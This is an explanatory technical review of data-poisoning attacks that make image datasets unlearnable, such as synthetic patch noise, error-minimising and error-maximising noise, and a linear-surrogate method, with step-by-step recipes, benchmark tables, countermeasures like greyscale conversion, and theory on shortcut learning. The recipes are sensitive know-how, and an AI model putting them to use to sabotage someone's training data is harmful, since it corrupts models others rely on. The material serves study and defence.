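Region patterns are class-wise, so a single leaked original exposes the pattern for its whole class. Yu and colleagues designed random noise that differs from image to image but remains linearly separable by class. Their method needs the labels and the image size, but not the images. For 32 × 32 images and patches 8 pixels wide, it works as follows for one colour channel:

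1. Represent each perturbation by a 5 × 5 grid of numbers, which is a point in 25 dimensions. A hypercube in that space has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, corners. Assign each class a different corner at random.
2. For every image in a class, draw 25 independent Gaussian numbers. Multiply them by a random matrix *A*, which is the same for the whole class. This turns a round cloud of points into a stretched and tilted one with covariance *A*ᵀ*A*, so each class varies in its own way.
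3. Move the cloud to the class's corner by adding the corner's coordinates to every point. If the edges of the hypercube are long enough compared with the clouds, a hyperplane can separate any two classes.
4. Copy each of the 25 numbers into an 8 × 8 patch. Join the patches into a 40 × 40 picture and crop it to 32 × 32.
5. Scale the result to the allowed Euclidean length, (6/255)√*d*, and add it to an image with the matching label.

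The whole procedure took under three seconds for both CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset. Error-minimising noise took about 3,500 seconds for CIFAR-10 and more than 28,000 seconds for the ImageNet subset.

Yu and colleagues trained four networks on each of four datasets. The table gives their clean test accuracy.

| Dataset | Classes | ResNet-18, clean training | ResNet-18, poisoned training | Range over four networks, poisoned training |
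|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 96.2% | 8.0% | 7.8–18.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.7% | 13.5% | 10.6–28.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.8% | 9.0% | 7.6–10.9% |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 79.7% | 11.0% | 10.7–14.7% |

The accuracies for 100 classes are similar to those for ten, but random guessing would score only 1% with 100 classes, compared with 10% with ten. A network that reaches 9% or 11% on 100 classes has therefore still learned something about the real classes.

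Later papers found the attack somewhat weaker on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 23.92% for ResNet-18, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 25.75% in their 2023 paper, compared with the original 13.5%. Liu and colleagues limited the noise to a Euclidean length of 1, below the original 1.30, which could explain their higher figure. But the 2023 paper used the original length, so differences in training probably matter too. In both papers, the noise still lowered accuracy by about 67 percentage points or more.

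### Separable noise that fails

The fourth step, copying each number into a patch, is essential. When Yu and colleagues drew a separate number for every pixel value instead, a ResNet-18 trained with the usual random crops and flips kept a high clean test accuracy on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Cropping explains at least part of this. The usual crop for CIFAR-10 shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction, which gives 81 possible positions. A shift of one pixel completely misaligns noise that has an independent value at every pixel, while a pattern of 8-pixel patches still overlaps with itself by 7/8. Over all 81 positions the patches overlap by about half on average, so a network can recognise the pattern at any of them.

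The ablation also changed how the noise varies within a class. Without patches, the random points have as many dimensions as the image has pixel values, instead of 25 per channel. Class-wise random patterns are just as fine-grained, but training on them still reduced clean test accuracy to 10.03% in a 2023 study by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. Their network reached 94.37% on clean data, which suggests that they used crops and flips too. Fine-grained noise may make the attack fail only when it also varies from image to image.

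In the same paper, Yu and colleagues call linear separability a sufficient condition for the attack to succeed, but the noise without patches was also linearly separable, and it failed. The attack works only if the network can still pick out the pattern after the trainer's augmentations.

### What colour adds

A colour image has three channels instead of one, which triples *d* and multiplies the largest possible shift by √3, from 1.00 to 1.74 for 32 × 32 images at 8/255. The poisoner can also choose whether a pattern changes all three channels together, changes them independently or raises some while lowering others.

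In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together, so differences between channels vary much less than brightness does. This makes colour differences an excellent place for a pattern. They are also easy for the trainer to remove. A common formula for converting a pixel to greyscale is

$$\text{grey} = 0.299\,R + 0.587\,G + 0.114\,B$$

If the poisoner lowers red by ε and raises green by 0.39ε and blue by 0.61ε, the changes cancel in this sum and the pattern disappears.

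The table compares three ways to build a two-class pattern for small colour images. It assumes a budget of 8/255, signs that vary randomly from pixel to pixel, a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value and a correlation of 0.9 between any two channels at the same pixel. Each distance is measured from a class average to the midpoint between the two class averages.

| Pattern | Shift in colour | Distance in standard deviations | Shift after greyscale conversion | Distance in standard deviations |
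|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign in all three channels | 1.74 | 4.2 | 1.00 | 4.1 |
| Independent signs in each channel | 1.74 | 7.0 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Red against green and blue, as above | 1.24 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Converting the images to greyscale erases the pattern that separates the classes best in colour, but barely weakens the one that separates them least. A poisoner who expects this conversion would have to accept a weaker signal or use a larger perturbation budget.

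Liu and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with attacks from several papers. They also tried channel shuffling, which randomly reorders an image's red, green and blue channels. Each column gives the clean test accuracy of a ResNet-18, and all runs used crops and flips.

| Attack | Crops and flips only | With greyscale | With channel shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.45% | 88.84% | 91.99% |
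| Error-minimising | 24.82% | 89.15% | 57.64% |
| Synthetic patches (Yu and colleagues) | 23.92% | 82.79% | 73.04% |
| Neural tangent | 30.22% | 70.55% | 56.21% |
| Robust error-minimising | 23.24% | 69.35% | 64.37% |
| Autoregressive | 17.57% | 38.38% | 14.25% |
| Liu and colleagues' own method | 12.87% | 17.01% | 10.88% |

Greyscale conversion completely undoes the error-minimising attack, since the network does as well as one trained on clean greyscale images. Losing colour lowers accuracy on clean data by less than three percentage points. Against synthetic patches, the conversion restores nearly all of the lost accuracy. The patches' coarse grain probably weakens the attack further, because without colour they become faint lighter and darker squares, which natural differences in brightness can hide.

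Channel shuffling is less thorough against most of these attacks. It reorders the colour channels but keeps the differences between them, so a pattern appears in up to six versions. A network can learn several versions of the same pattern, and the intermediate accuracies for the error-minimising and neural tangent attacks suggest that it partly does.

Either change barely weakens the method of Liu and colleagues, which computes perturbations from a linear classifier trained on the images. Two attacks that compute perturbations by fooling a trained network are similarly robust, staying below 20% in both columns. A plausible reason is that these methods target features of the photographs themselves, many of which are visible without colour. Whether a linearly separable pattern survives the loss of colour therefore depends on which directions it uses. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang,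 Ni and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes greyscale conversion as a countermeasure that takes little computation but whose effect varies greatly from attack to attack.

### The missing step-by-step test

The number of classes, the number of pixels and the use of colour usually change together in published experiments, so it is hard to tell how much each affects an attack's strength. No published experiment appears to start with two greyscale classes, add more classes and then add colour, while keeping the same kind of planted direction throughout.

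The closest work concerns other questions. Suya and colleagues extended their analysis of inserted poison from pairs of handwritten digits to all ten by splitting the problem into one-vs-rest or pairwise tasks and reporting the most vulnerable one. This approach would also suit planted directions, since the worst-separated pair of classes determines whether the whole set is separable. Each stage would also need a clean baseline. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* describes an informal consensus that the ten digits together are not linearly separable, but some pairs are nearly separable without poisoning. A high linear fit rate for two poisoned digits would therefore be weak evidence, by itself, that the poison had made them separable.

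### A direction along a single pixel

All the patterns so far spread a small change over many pixels. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead makes a large change to a single pixel. For each class, the attack picks one position and gives the pixel there the same colour in every image of that class. The planted direction is zero except in the entries for that pixel's red, green and blue values.

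The usual limit of 8/255 per value is only about an eighth of the assumed standard deviation of 0.25, so the method drops it. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1, which gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of √3, or about 1.73. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation of almost exactly the same length.

A linear classifier can use the dot only if the dot's colour is extreme. A weighted sum of red, green and blue is largest at a corner of the colour range, such as pure red or pure white, so the classifier can give higher scores to pixels near that corner. It can't single out a medium grey, because the sum rises or falls steadily through grey. Some clean images will have the extreme colour at the dot's position by chance, so the best positions are those where that colour is rare in the other classes.

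Hapuarachchi and Xiong found a strong linear relationship between the poisoned images and their labels. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on such images in their 2023 paper, its weights showed which pixel had been altered for each class. Changing one pixel per image lowered ResNet-18's clean test accuracy to 15.35%, compared with 25.75% for patch noise in the same experiments. Greyscale conversion should weaken the linear signal whenever the chosen colour isn't black or white. Pure green, for example, becomes a grey of 0.587, which is no longer an extreme value. A deep network might still detect an isolated dot, however.

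## How do attacks find their directions by optimisation?

A poisoner can draw patterns at random, but most published attacks compute them. The poisoner trains a surrogate model, a classifier that stands in for the trainer's, and uses its gradients to adjust the perturbations. Researchers later found that the first attacks of this kind make classes linearly separable, although they were not designed to, and a 2026 method applies this finding by replacing the deep surrogate with a linear one.

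Most of these methods share one basic step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓℓ, shows how a small change to each pixel value would raise or lower the surrogate's loss. Projected gradient descent moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that lowers the loss, then clips the total change to the budget:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta - \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big)$$

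With a plus sign in place of the minus, the same step raises the loss.

### Approximating the two-level problem

The poisoner wants a classifier trained on poisoned images to have a high loss on clean ones. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, approached this problem with a method known as DeepConfuse. They trained a second network, a noise generator *g*, which takes an image and outputs a perturbation. Its last layer scales the output so that it cannot exceed ε. Each of 500 rounds has two stages:

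1. Start a new classifier and train it on the poisoned images *x* + *g*(*x*), recording its parameters at every step.
2. Go back through the record. At each point, compute what one training step on poisoned images would do to the classifier, and adjust the generator so that the resulting classifier has a higher loss on clean images.

The second stage differentiates through only one training step instead of the whole training run. Feng and colleagues separated the stages because the two networks did not converge when trained alternately. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the clean test accuracy of a small network from 77.28% to 28.77%.

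Feng and colleagues also gave the trained network the perturbations without the photographs. It assigned 78.57% of the training perturbations to the right class, and 72.98% of those generated for test images. The generator never receives a label as input, so the class information in its perturbations must come from the image. Feng and colleagues hypothesised that the attack works because deep networks are partly linear inside.

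Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, replaced the training run with a formula. They used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one image changes a network's output for another:

$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)\big]$$

According to the supplement to *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, a very wide network behaves during training almost like a linear function of its parameters. If it trains on squared error, its average prediction for a set *V* of clean validation images has a closed form:

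$$\bar f_t(V) = K_{VD}\,K_{DD}^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta t K_{DD}}\big)\,Y_D$$

Here *D* is the poisoned training set, *Y_D* its labels, η the learning rate and *t* the length of training. *K_VD* holds the kernel values between validation and training images, and *K_DD* those between pairs of training images. The poisoner can differentiate this formula with respect to the perturbations and raise the validation loss by gradient ascent, without training a surrogate. Yuan and Wu report that the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 33%. But the kernel matrix for 50,000 training images has 2.5 billion entries, so the method needs a lot of memory and computation for large datasets.

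### Lowering or raising the training loss

In January 2021, Huang and colleagues replaced the two-level problem with an easier one, in which the perturbations and the surrogate both lower the same loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The result is called error-minimising noise. To make a separate perturbation for each CIFAR-10 image, the attacker trains the surrogate for ten steps on the perturbed images, then takes 20 gradient steps on each image's perturbation to lower the loss. This cycle repeats until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. For class-wise noise, the attacker updates a pattern shared by the whole class, taking one step at a time on each image, and a fifth of the training images is enough. The surrogate trains only briefly in each cycle, presumably because a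 well-trained one would already have a low loss, leaving little for the perturbations to reduce.

Huang and colleagues reasoned that a network learns nothing from an image with almost no loss. They also wrote that sample-wise noise has no explicit correlation with the label, but later measurements contradicted this. One of their experiments already suggested that the noise did not depend much on the individual photographs. They computed class-wise patterns on ImageNet and added them to similar CIFAR-10 classes, such as the hummingbird pattern to birds and the zebra pattern to horses. Clean test accuracy fell to around 10% for three networks.

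Five months later, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the opposite. They trained a surrogate on clean images, kept its parameters θ* fixed, and took 250 gradient steps per image to raise its loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Adversarial examples are images altered to fool a model that has already been trained. Fowl and colleagues used them as training data with their original labels, which lowered ResNet-18's clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.56% to 6.25%. Huang and colleagues had earlier computed error-maximising noise separately for each image, using 20 steps, and found that a network could still learn from the images. Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to the number of steps, although Fowl and colleagues also applied random crops and similar changes while computing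 the noise.

A targeted version pushes every image of a class towards one chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the targeted and untargeted versions both leave accuracy near 7%. On the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the untargeted version lowered accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63% and the targeted version lowered it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues found that untargeted attacks can push most images into a few classes. They suspect that such perturbations carry too little information about the label for a network to rely on them.

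Relabelling each poisoned CIFAR-10 image with the class the surrogate misclassified it as raised a new network's accuracy on clean images from 6.25% to 75.69%. Error-maximising noise therefore carries real features of other classes, not just an arbitrary code for the label.

### A linear model can classify the noise

By 2022, several attacks were effective, but the explanations for them seemed incompatible. Yu and colleagues compared the attacks' perturbations directly. They plotted the perturbations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together, and saw that perturbations from the same class formed clusters. They also labelled each CIFAR-10 perturbation with the class of its image and trained two simple models to predict the label. The table gives the models' training accuracy.

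| Input | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Neural tangent | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimising | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-maximising, untargeted | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 100.0% | 100.0% |

All these perturbations are sample-wise. The linear model classifies error-minimising noise perfectly, so the noise does correlate with the label and is linearly separable by class.

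Yu and colleagues tested whether the linear patterns came from the surrogate's architecture. The surrogates used ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning its outputs are linear functions of the pixels within each of many regions. This alone might make its gradients produce linear patterns. They replaced ReLU with Tanh, a smooth curve, and recomputed the error-minimising and error-maximising noise. The linear model still fitted 100% of the error-minimising and targeted error-maximising perturbations, and 92.7% of the untargeted ones. This rules out ReLU as the cause for those attacks, but they did not report the same check for DeepConfuse or neural tangent noise.

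### Why do opposite objectives give similar noise?

There is an exact answer if the surrogate is itself linear. Suppose that it has a weight vector *w*ₖ for each class *k* and gives that class a probability *p*ₖ. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradient for an image of class *y* is

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y$$

With two classes A and B, the gradient for an image in class A becomes *p*_B(*w*_B − *w*_A). The probability *p*_B varies between images but is always positive, so the gradient has the same signs for every image in the class. With enough steps, the error-minimising attack adds ε·sign(*w*_A − *w*_B) to every image in class A and subtracts it from every image in class B. The error-maximising attack does the reverse. Both attacks therefore add a single pattern with opposite signs to the two classes, so a flat boundary can separate the perturbations.

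With more than two classes, the gradient for each image also depends on the probabilities the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes. An untargeted attack may push one cat image towards "dog" and another towards "frog", while a targeted attack pushes all cat images towards the same class. This may explain why a linear model fits 91.5% of the untargeted perturbations but all of the targeted ones.

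For deep surrogates, the argument is only a conjecture. Their gradients change from image to image, so the noise is separable only if the gradients within a class have enough in common. The measurements suggest that they do. Error-minimising noise may also reinforce itself, because the surrogate trains on the perturbations while they are still being optimised. If the surrogate learns a faint regularity in a class's noise, the next gradient steps will strengthen it.

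DeepConfuse and the neural tangent attack are harder to explain this way, because they directly raise the loss on clean images. A pattern that is consistent within each class easily draws training away from the real features, so a search for harmful noise may often find such a pattern. Very wide networks are nearly linear in their parameters but not in the pixels, so their near-linearity is not enough to explain why these attacks find separable noise. The autoregressive attack also shows that attacks do not have to produce separable noise.

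### Computing the noise from a linear model alone

If a linear model can classify the perturbations, it may also be able to generate them. Liu and colleagues tested this idea in January 2026 with Perturbation-Induced Linearization. Their surrogate model multiplies the pixel values by a weight matrix *W* and adds no constant. For CIFAR-10, it has 30,720 weights, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters.

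The method chooses a perturbation δ for each image and then subtracts it, so the poisoned image is *x* − δ. It minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L(\delta) = \lambda\,\text{CE}\big(\delta W,\ y\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{KL}\big((x-\delta)W,\ \text{uniform}\big)$$

The first term is the surrogate's cross-entropy on the perturbation δ alone. It is small when the surrogate assigns δ to the image's true class with high probability. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the surrogate's class probabilities for the poisoned image are from equal. It is small when the surrogate gives every class about the same probability.

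The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train the linear surrogate on the clean images for 30 iterations, then fix its weights.
2. Fill each perturbation with random values between −8/255 and 8/255.
3. Take 30 gradient steps on each perturbation to lower *L*, clipping every value to the budget after each step.
4. Subtract the finished perturbations from the images and keep the original labels.

The paper gives the step size as 8/255 in the main text and 8/2550 in the appendix. Thirty steps of either size can move a pixel value across its whole permitted range.

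Subtracting the perturbation δ from the photograph *x* allows the two losses to work together. Because the surrogate is linear, its scores satisfy (*x* − δ)*W* = *xW* − δ*W*. If the surrogate scores δ highly for the true class, subtracting δ therefore lowers the photograph's score for that class. Adding δ would raise that score and work against the second loss. With subtraction, the trainer's network learns to associate each label with the negative of its class's perturbation.

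The method is also closely related to error-maximising noise. The first loss pulls δ towards the weights of the true class and away from those of the other classes. Subtracting δ therefore moves the image the opposite way, in almost the same direction as an error-maximising attack on the linear surrogate would.

### How much each loss contributes

The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses. Liu and colleagues varied λ and measured ResNet-18's clean test accuracy after training with crops and flips.

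| λ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (second loss only) | 90.71% | 69.66% |
| 0.1 | 83.99% | 67.45% |
| 0.3 | 38.57% | 5.46% |
| 0.5 | 26.13% | 2.47% |
| 0.9 | 15.98% | 1.66% |
| 1 (first loss only) | 13.12% | 1.69% |

The second loss has almost no effect by itself. It only cancels the features that the linear surrogate detects in each photograph, and a linear model misclassifies about half of the training images. The resulting perturbations therefore predict the label poorly, and a deep network can still use features that a linear model does not detect.

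Liu and colleagues chose λ = 0.9 because it gave the most consistent results across six augmentation settings. The evidence that it beats λ = 1 is weak. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averages 14.8% over the six settings at λ = 0.9 and 16.5% at λ = 1, and nearly all of the difference comes from Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Results for the same setting also vary between runs. With λ = 0.9 and only crops and flips, they report 12.77%, 12.87% and 15.98% in different tables.

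At λ = 1, the loss no longer depends on the photograph. Every image in a class then has the same objective, so perturbations within a class differ only because of their random starting values. The part of the method responsible for most of the attack's effect is therefore close to a class-wise pattern derived from the weights of a linear classifier. The attack still works, though less reliably, when the surrogate is untrained and its weights are random. The method then comes close to giving each class a random pattern.

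### Accuracy across datasets and networks

Liu and colleagues trained five networks on each of four poisoned datasets. The first row shows the range of accuracies after training on clean data, and the other rows show accuracy on clean test data after training on poisoned data.

| Network | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five, clean training | 95.22–95.95% | 89.54–93.51% | 64.57–75.22% | 36.04–76.98% |
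| ResNet-18 | 15.94% | 12.77% | 2.11% | 2.26% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.19% | 20.32% | 1.18% | 2.26% |
| VGG-19 | 9.12% | 15.22% | 1.40% | 1.36% |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.57% | 17.70% | 1.23% | 3.14% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 28.48% | 14.05% | 0.99% | 2.20% |

The surrogate does not model the convolutional layers that all five networks use, yet its noise works against each of them. The results are strongest with 100 classes, where every network's accuracy is within about two percentage points of the 1% expected from random guessing, much closer than with synthetic patches. The weakest result is for MobileNet-V2 on SVHN, which reaches 28.48% accuracy.

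### What the extra computation buys

Liu and colleagues also timed the generation of noise for CIFAR-10. The next table lists these times with ResNet-18's clean test accuracy after ordinary training with crops and flips, and after adversarial training. In adversarial training, the trainer perturbs the images at each step to raise the model's loss. The last two columns give the results for perturbations of up to 2/255 and 4/255. Self-ensemble protection is an error-maximising method that uses several snapshots of a surrogate saved during its training.

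| Attack | Time in seconds | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, 2/255 | Adversarial training, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.45% | 88.31% | 86.41% |
| Synthetic patches | 2.5 | 23.92% | 69.65% | 84.70% |
| Linear surrogate | 41 | 12.87% | 78.15% | 83.36% |
| Error-minimising | 1,650 | 24.82% | 87.04% | 85.91% |
| Autoregressive | 15,230 | 17.57% | 71.07% | 73.11% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 26,780 | 8.94% | 80.63% | 74.34% |
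| Error-maximising, targeted | 40,140 | 19.11% | 80.56% | 83.93% |
| Robust error-minimising | 54,460 | 23.24% | 29.01% | 42.84% |

The linear surrogate is about 40 times faster than error-minimising noise and 1,300 times faster than the robust version of that noise. These timings don't include DeepConfuse, but according to Fowl and colleagues, training its generator takes five to seven GPU days for simple datasets.

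The exact ratios depend heavily on the implementation and the hardware. Yu and colleagues needed about 4,100 seconds for error-maximising noise on CIFAR-10, a tenth of the time in the table, but about twice the table's time for error-minimising noise. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite another comparison in which error-maximising noise took about half an hour and neural tangent noise took 5.2 hours. The linear surrogate is still faster than the deep ones despite most of these discrepancies, but the order of the slower methods depends on which measurements are used.

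The slower methods gain little against ordinary training. Only self-ensemble protection gives a lower accuracy than the linear surrogate. That accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing, and Liu and colleagues do not count a drop below that level as an improvement.

The robust version's extra computation does pay off against adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) starts from the observation that a trainer can still raise the loss on error-minimising images by perturbing them again, so the images still have something to teach. The attack therefore includes the trainer's perturbation σ, with its own limit ρ, in the objective:

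$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{\|\sigma_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+\sigma_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The method is slow because the poisoner must search for the σ that raises the loss most before each adjustment to δ. But it keeps clean test accuracy at 42.84% when the trainer uses perturbations of 4/255, while no other attack in the table brings accuracy below 73%. The advantage disappears at 8/255, where accuracy reaches 82.67%, slightly above the 80.59% that Liu and colleagues measured for clean data under the same training.

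Hapuarachchi and Xiong found a similar advantage with VGG-19 at 4/255. Accuracy was 51.09% for the robust noise, 72.41% for ordinary error-minimising noise and 83.41% for neural tangent noise. It was only 12.20% for the one-pixel shortcut, which needs no surrogate but exceeds the usual limit on each pixel's change. Liu and colleagues propose combining a linear surrogate with adversarial training, which might require less computation while staying within that limit, but they leave this for future work.

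## Why do classifiers trained on these images fail on clean ones?

A classifier trained on poisoned images comes to rely on the planted pattern, which clean images lack. The poisoned photographs still show cats and ships, so the classifier could have learned to recognise those too and used them when the pattern was missing. Its accuracy on clean images still falls almost to the level of guessing, either because it learned the natural features but something outweighs them, or because it never learned them properly. A linear classifier fails in the first way. Deep networks can fail in both ways, depending on the attack.

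### A worked case with two features

Suppose a linear classifier sorts images into classes A and B using two independent Gaussian variables. The first, *p*, is the image's position along the planted direction. The second, *n*, measures a natural feature of the photograph, such as how green the background is.

| Feature | Average in class A | Average in class B | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
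| Planted, in poisoned images | +1.74 | −1.74 | 0.25 |
| Planted, in clean images | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural, in all images | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The best linear classifier for the poisoned images weights each feature by its class average divided by its variance:

$$w_p = \frac{1.74}{0.25^2} \approx 27.8, \qquad w_n = \frac{0.5}{1^2} = 0.5$$

The planted feature (*p*) gets about 56 times the weight of the natural one (*n*), so the classifier assigns an image to class A whenever 56*p* + *n* is positive. On poisoned images, each class average lies 6.98 standard deviations from the boundary, and errors almost never occur. Without the natural feature, the distance would be 6.96, so including that feature barely improves classification of these images.

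Now take a clean image from class A. The planted feature averages zero, so the score averages only 0.5, all of it from the natural feature. But *p* still varies from photograph to photograph, and the classifier multiplies that variation by 56. If Φ(*z*) is the share of a Gaussian distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean, the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{(56\times 0.25)^2 + 1^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.036) \approx 51\%$$

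A classifier using only the natural feature would have an accuracy of Φ(0.5), or 69%, on clean images. The poisoned classifier also uses this feature with the correct sign, but it fails because random variation along the planted direction changes the score with a standard deviation of 14, which is much larger than the natural feature's signal of 0.5.

Classifiers do worse on clean images when the planted direction has less natural variation. The best weight for that direction grows with the inverse of the variance, so the random part of the score grows as the standard deviation shrinks. But if the standard deviation is exactly zero, the planted term is zero on clean images and accuracy returns to 69%.

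Gradient descent, the usual training method, approaches the best weights gradually. If both weights start at zero, the first step changes them in proportion to the class averages, so their ratio is 3.5 to 1. That classifier already sorts the poisoned images almost perfectly, and it would get 65% of clean images right. As training continues, the ratio moves towards 56 to 1 and clean accuracy falls towards 51%, passing 57% by the time the ratio reaches 10 to 1.

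### Shortcut learning

Deep networks build their own features from the pixels, so they may also fail to learn the natural ones. "Shortcut learning" is a model's reliance on a feature that predicts the labels in its training data but not elsewhere. Yu and colleagues cite one experiment in which networks failed to recognise cows without grass behind them, and another in which language models used the word "not" to predict negative labels. They argue that attackers deliberately create such a shortcut when they poison data. The planted shortcut is much fainter than a grass background, and it lies on top of the object that the network should recognise.

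The predictions of poisoned networks suggest that drowning does not fully explain the failure. In the two-feature case, the linear classifier would be more than 99% confident about roughly three-quarters of clean images, although it is wrong about nearly half of them. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained entirely on images from their linear-surrogate attack was highly uncertain about clean test images and sorted most of them into a few classes, such as cars, birds and trucks. This looks more like a network failing to detect the features it learned to rely on.

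### Why networks prefer simple features

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict the label equally well. This tendency is called simplicity bias. To make it precise, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined a feature's complexity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if the feature puts one class on the left and the other on the right, and more if the classes alternate along the feature in several bands.

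One theorem covers data with one linear feature, one three-band feature and many columns of random noise, where either of the first two features predicts the label perfectly. It shows that, after training, a network with one hidden layer gives the linear feature a weight roughly √*d* times larger than the three-band feature, where *d* is the number of inputs. The weights on the three-band feature barely move from their random starting values. Both results hold even when the classes lie much closer together along the linear feature than along the three-band feature.

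Shah and colleagues made test images by stacking a handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired 0s with cars, and the other paired 1s with trucks. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. When they replaced the photographs with random ones from either class, the networks' predictions hardly changed, but when they scrambled the digits, accuracy fell to chance. The photographs were also useful for telling the classes apart, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

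Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more accurate. In another experiment, a linear feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while several seven-band features each allowed 100%. The networks used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on test data. The same networks learned the banded features perfectly when the linear feature was removed, so they had enough capacity and data.

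This matches what a poisoner wants, but the experiments differ from poisoning in important ways. The digits were at full contrast and occupied their own half of the image, and there were only two classes. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier evidence came from partly artificial datasets, where it is easier to say what a feature is. They rigorously define the bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that the bias can do harm even on balanced datasets without an obvious shortcut, if a model finds some groups of images more complex than others.

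In this literature, "simple" describes the rule a network has to learn. A simple rule can detect a pattern that looks complicated. For example, a random pattern of 3,072 plus and minus signs has no visible structure, but a single weighted sum detects it.

### How the training signal fades

Simplicity bias describes which feature wins. Gradient starvation offers a reason why the others then stop improving. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, each image's push on the network is proportional to

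$$1 - P(\text{correct class})$$

At the start of training, the network gives each class a probability of about one half, so this factor is 0.5. Suppose the planted pattern alone then raises the probability of the correct class to 99.3%. The factor falls to 0.007, and the image contributes about 70 times less to training than before. This reduction applies to every feature in the image. The network learns little from a cat's ears, even though they are as informative as before, because there is almost no error left to correct.

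*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" to describe how the most frequent features in a dataset can prevent a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. A planted pattern appears in every training image, so no feature can be more frequent. The paper's proofs rest on strong assumptions, but one of these, linear separability, holds for many poisoned datasets.

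A later paper, *Gradient Starvation* (2020), includes an experiment whose geometry closely resembles that of poisoning. A network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. Shifting the points slightly opened a gap of 0.1, just wide enough for a straight line, and the network then used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

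The same paper defines starvation mathematically. Let *s*₁ be the strength of one feature in the training data and *z*₂* the trained network's response to another. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_2^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening the first weakens the network's final response to the second. The paper proves this inequality for two classes and two weakly coupled features in very wide networks, when the first feature is the stronger. It also proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights. A network then cannot drive its loss to almost nothing by becoming extremely confident on the strength of one feature, so the others keep receiving a signal.

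Liu and colleagues showed how quickly a planted pattern comes to dominate training. While a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned images, they used cosine similarity to compare the parameter changes those images produced with the changes the clean originals would have produced. A similarity of 1 means that the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Attack | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
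|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic patches | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Linear surrogate | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Autoregressive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | −0.04 |

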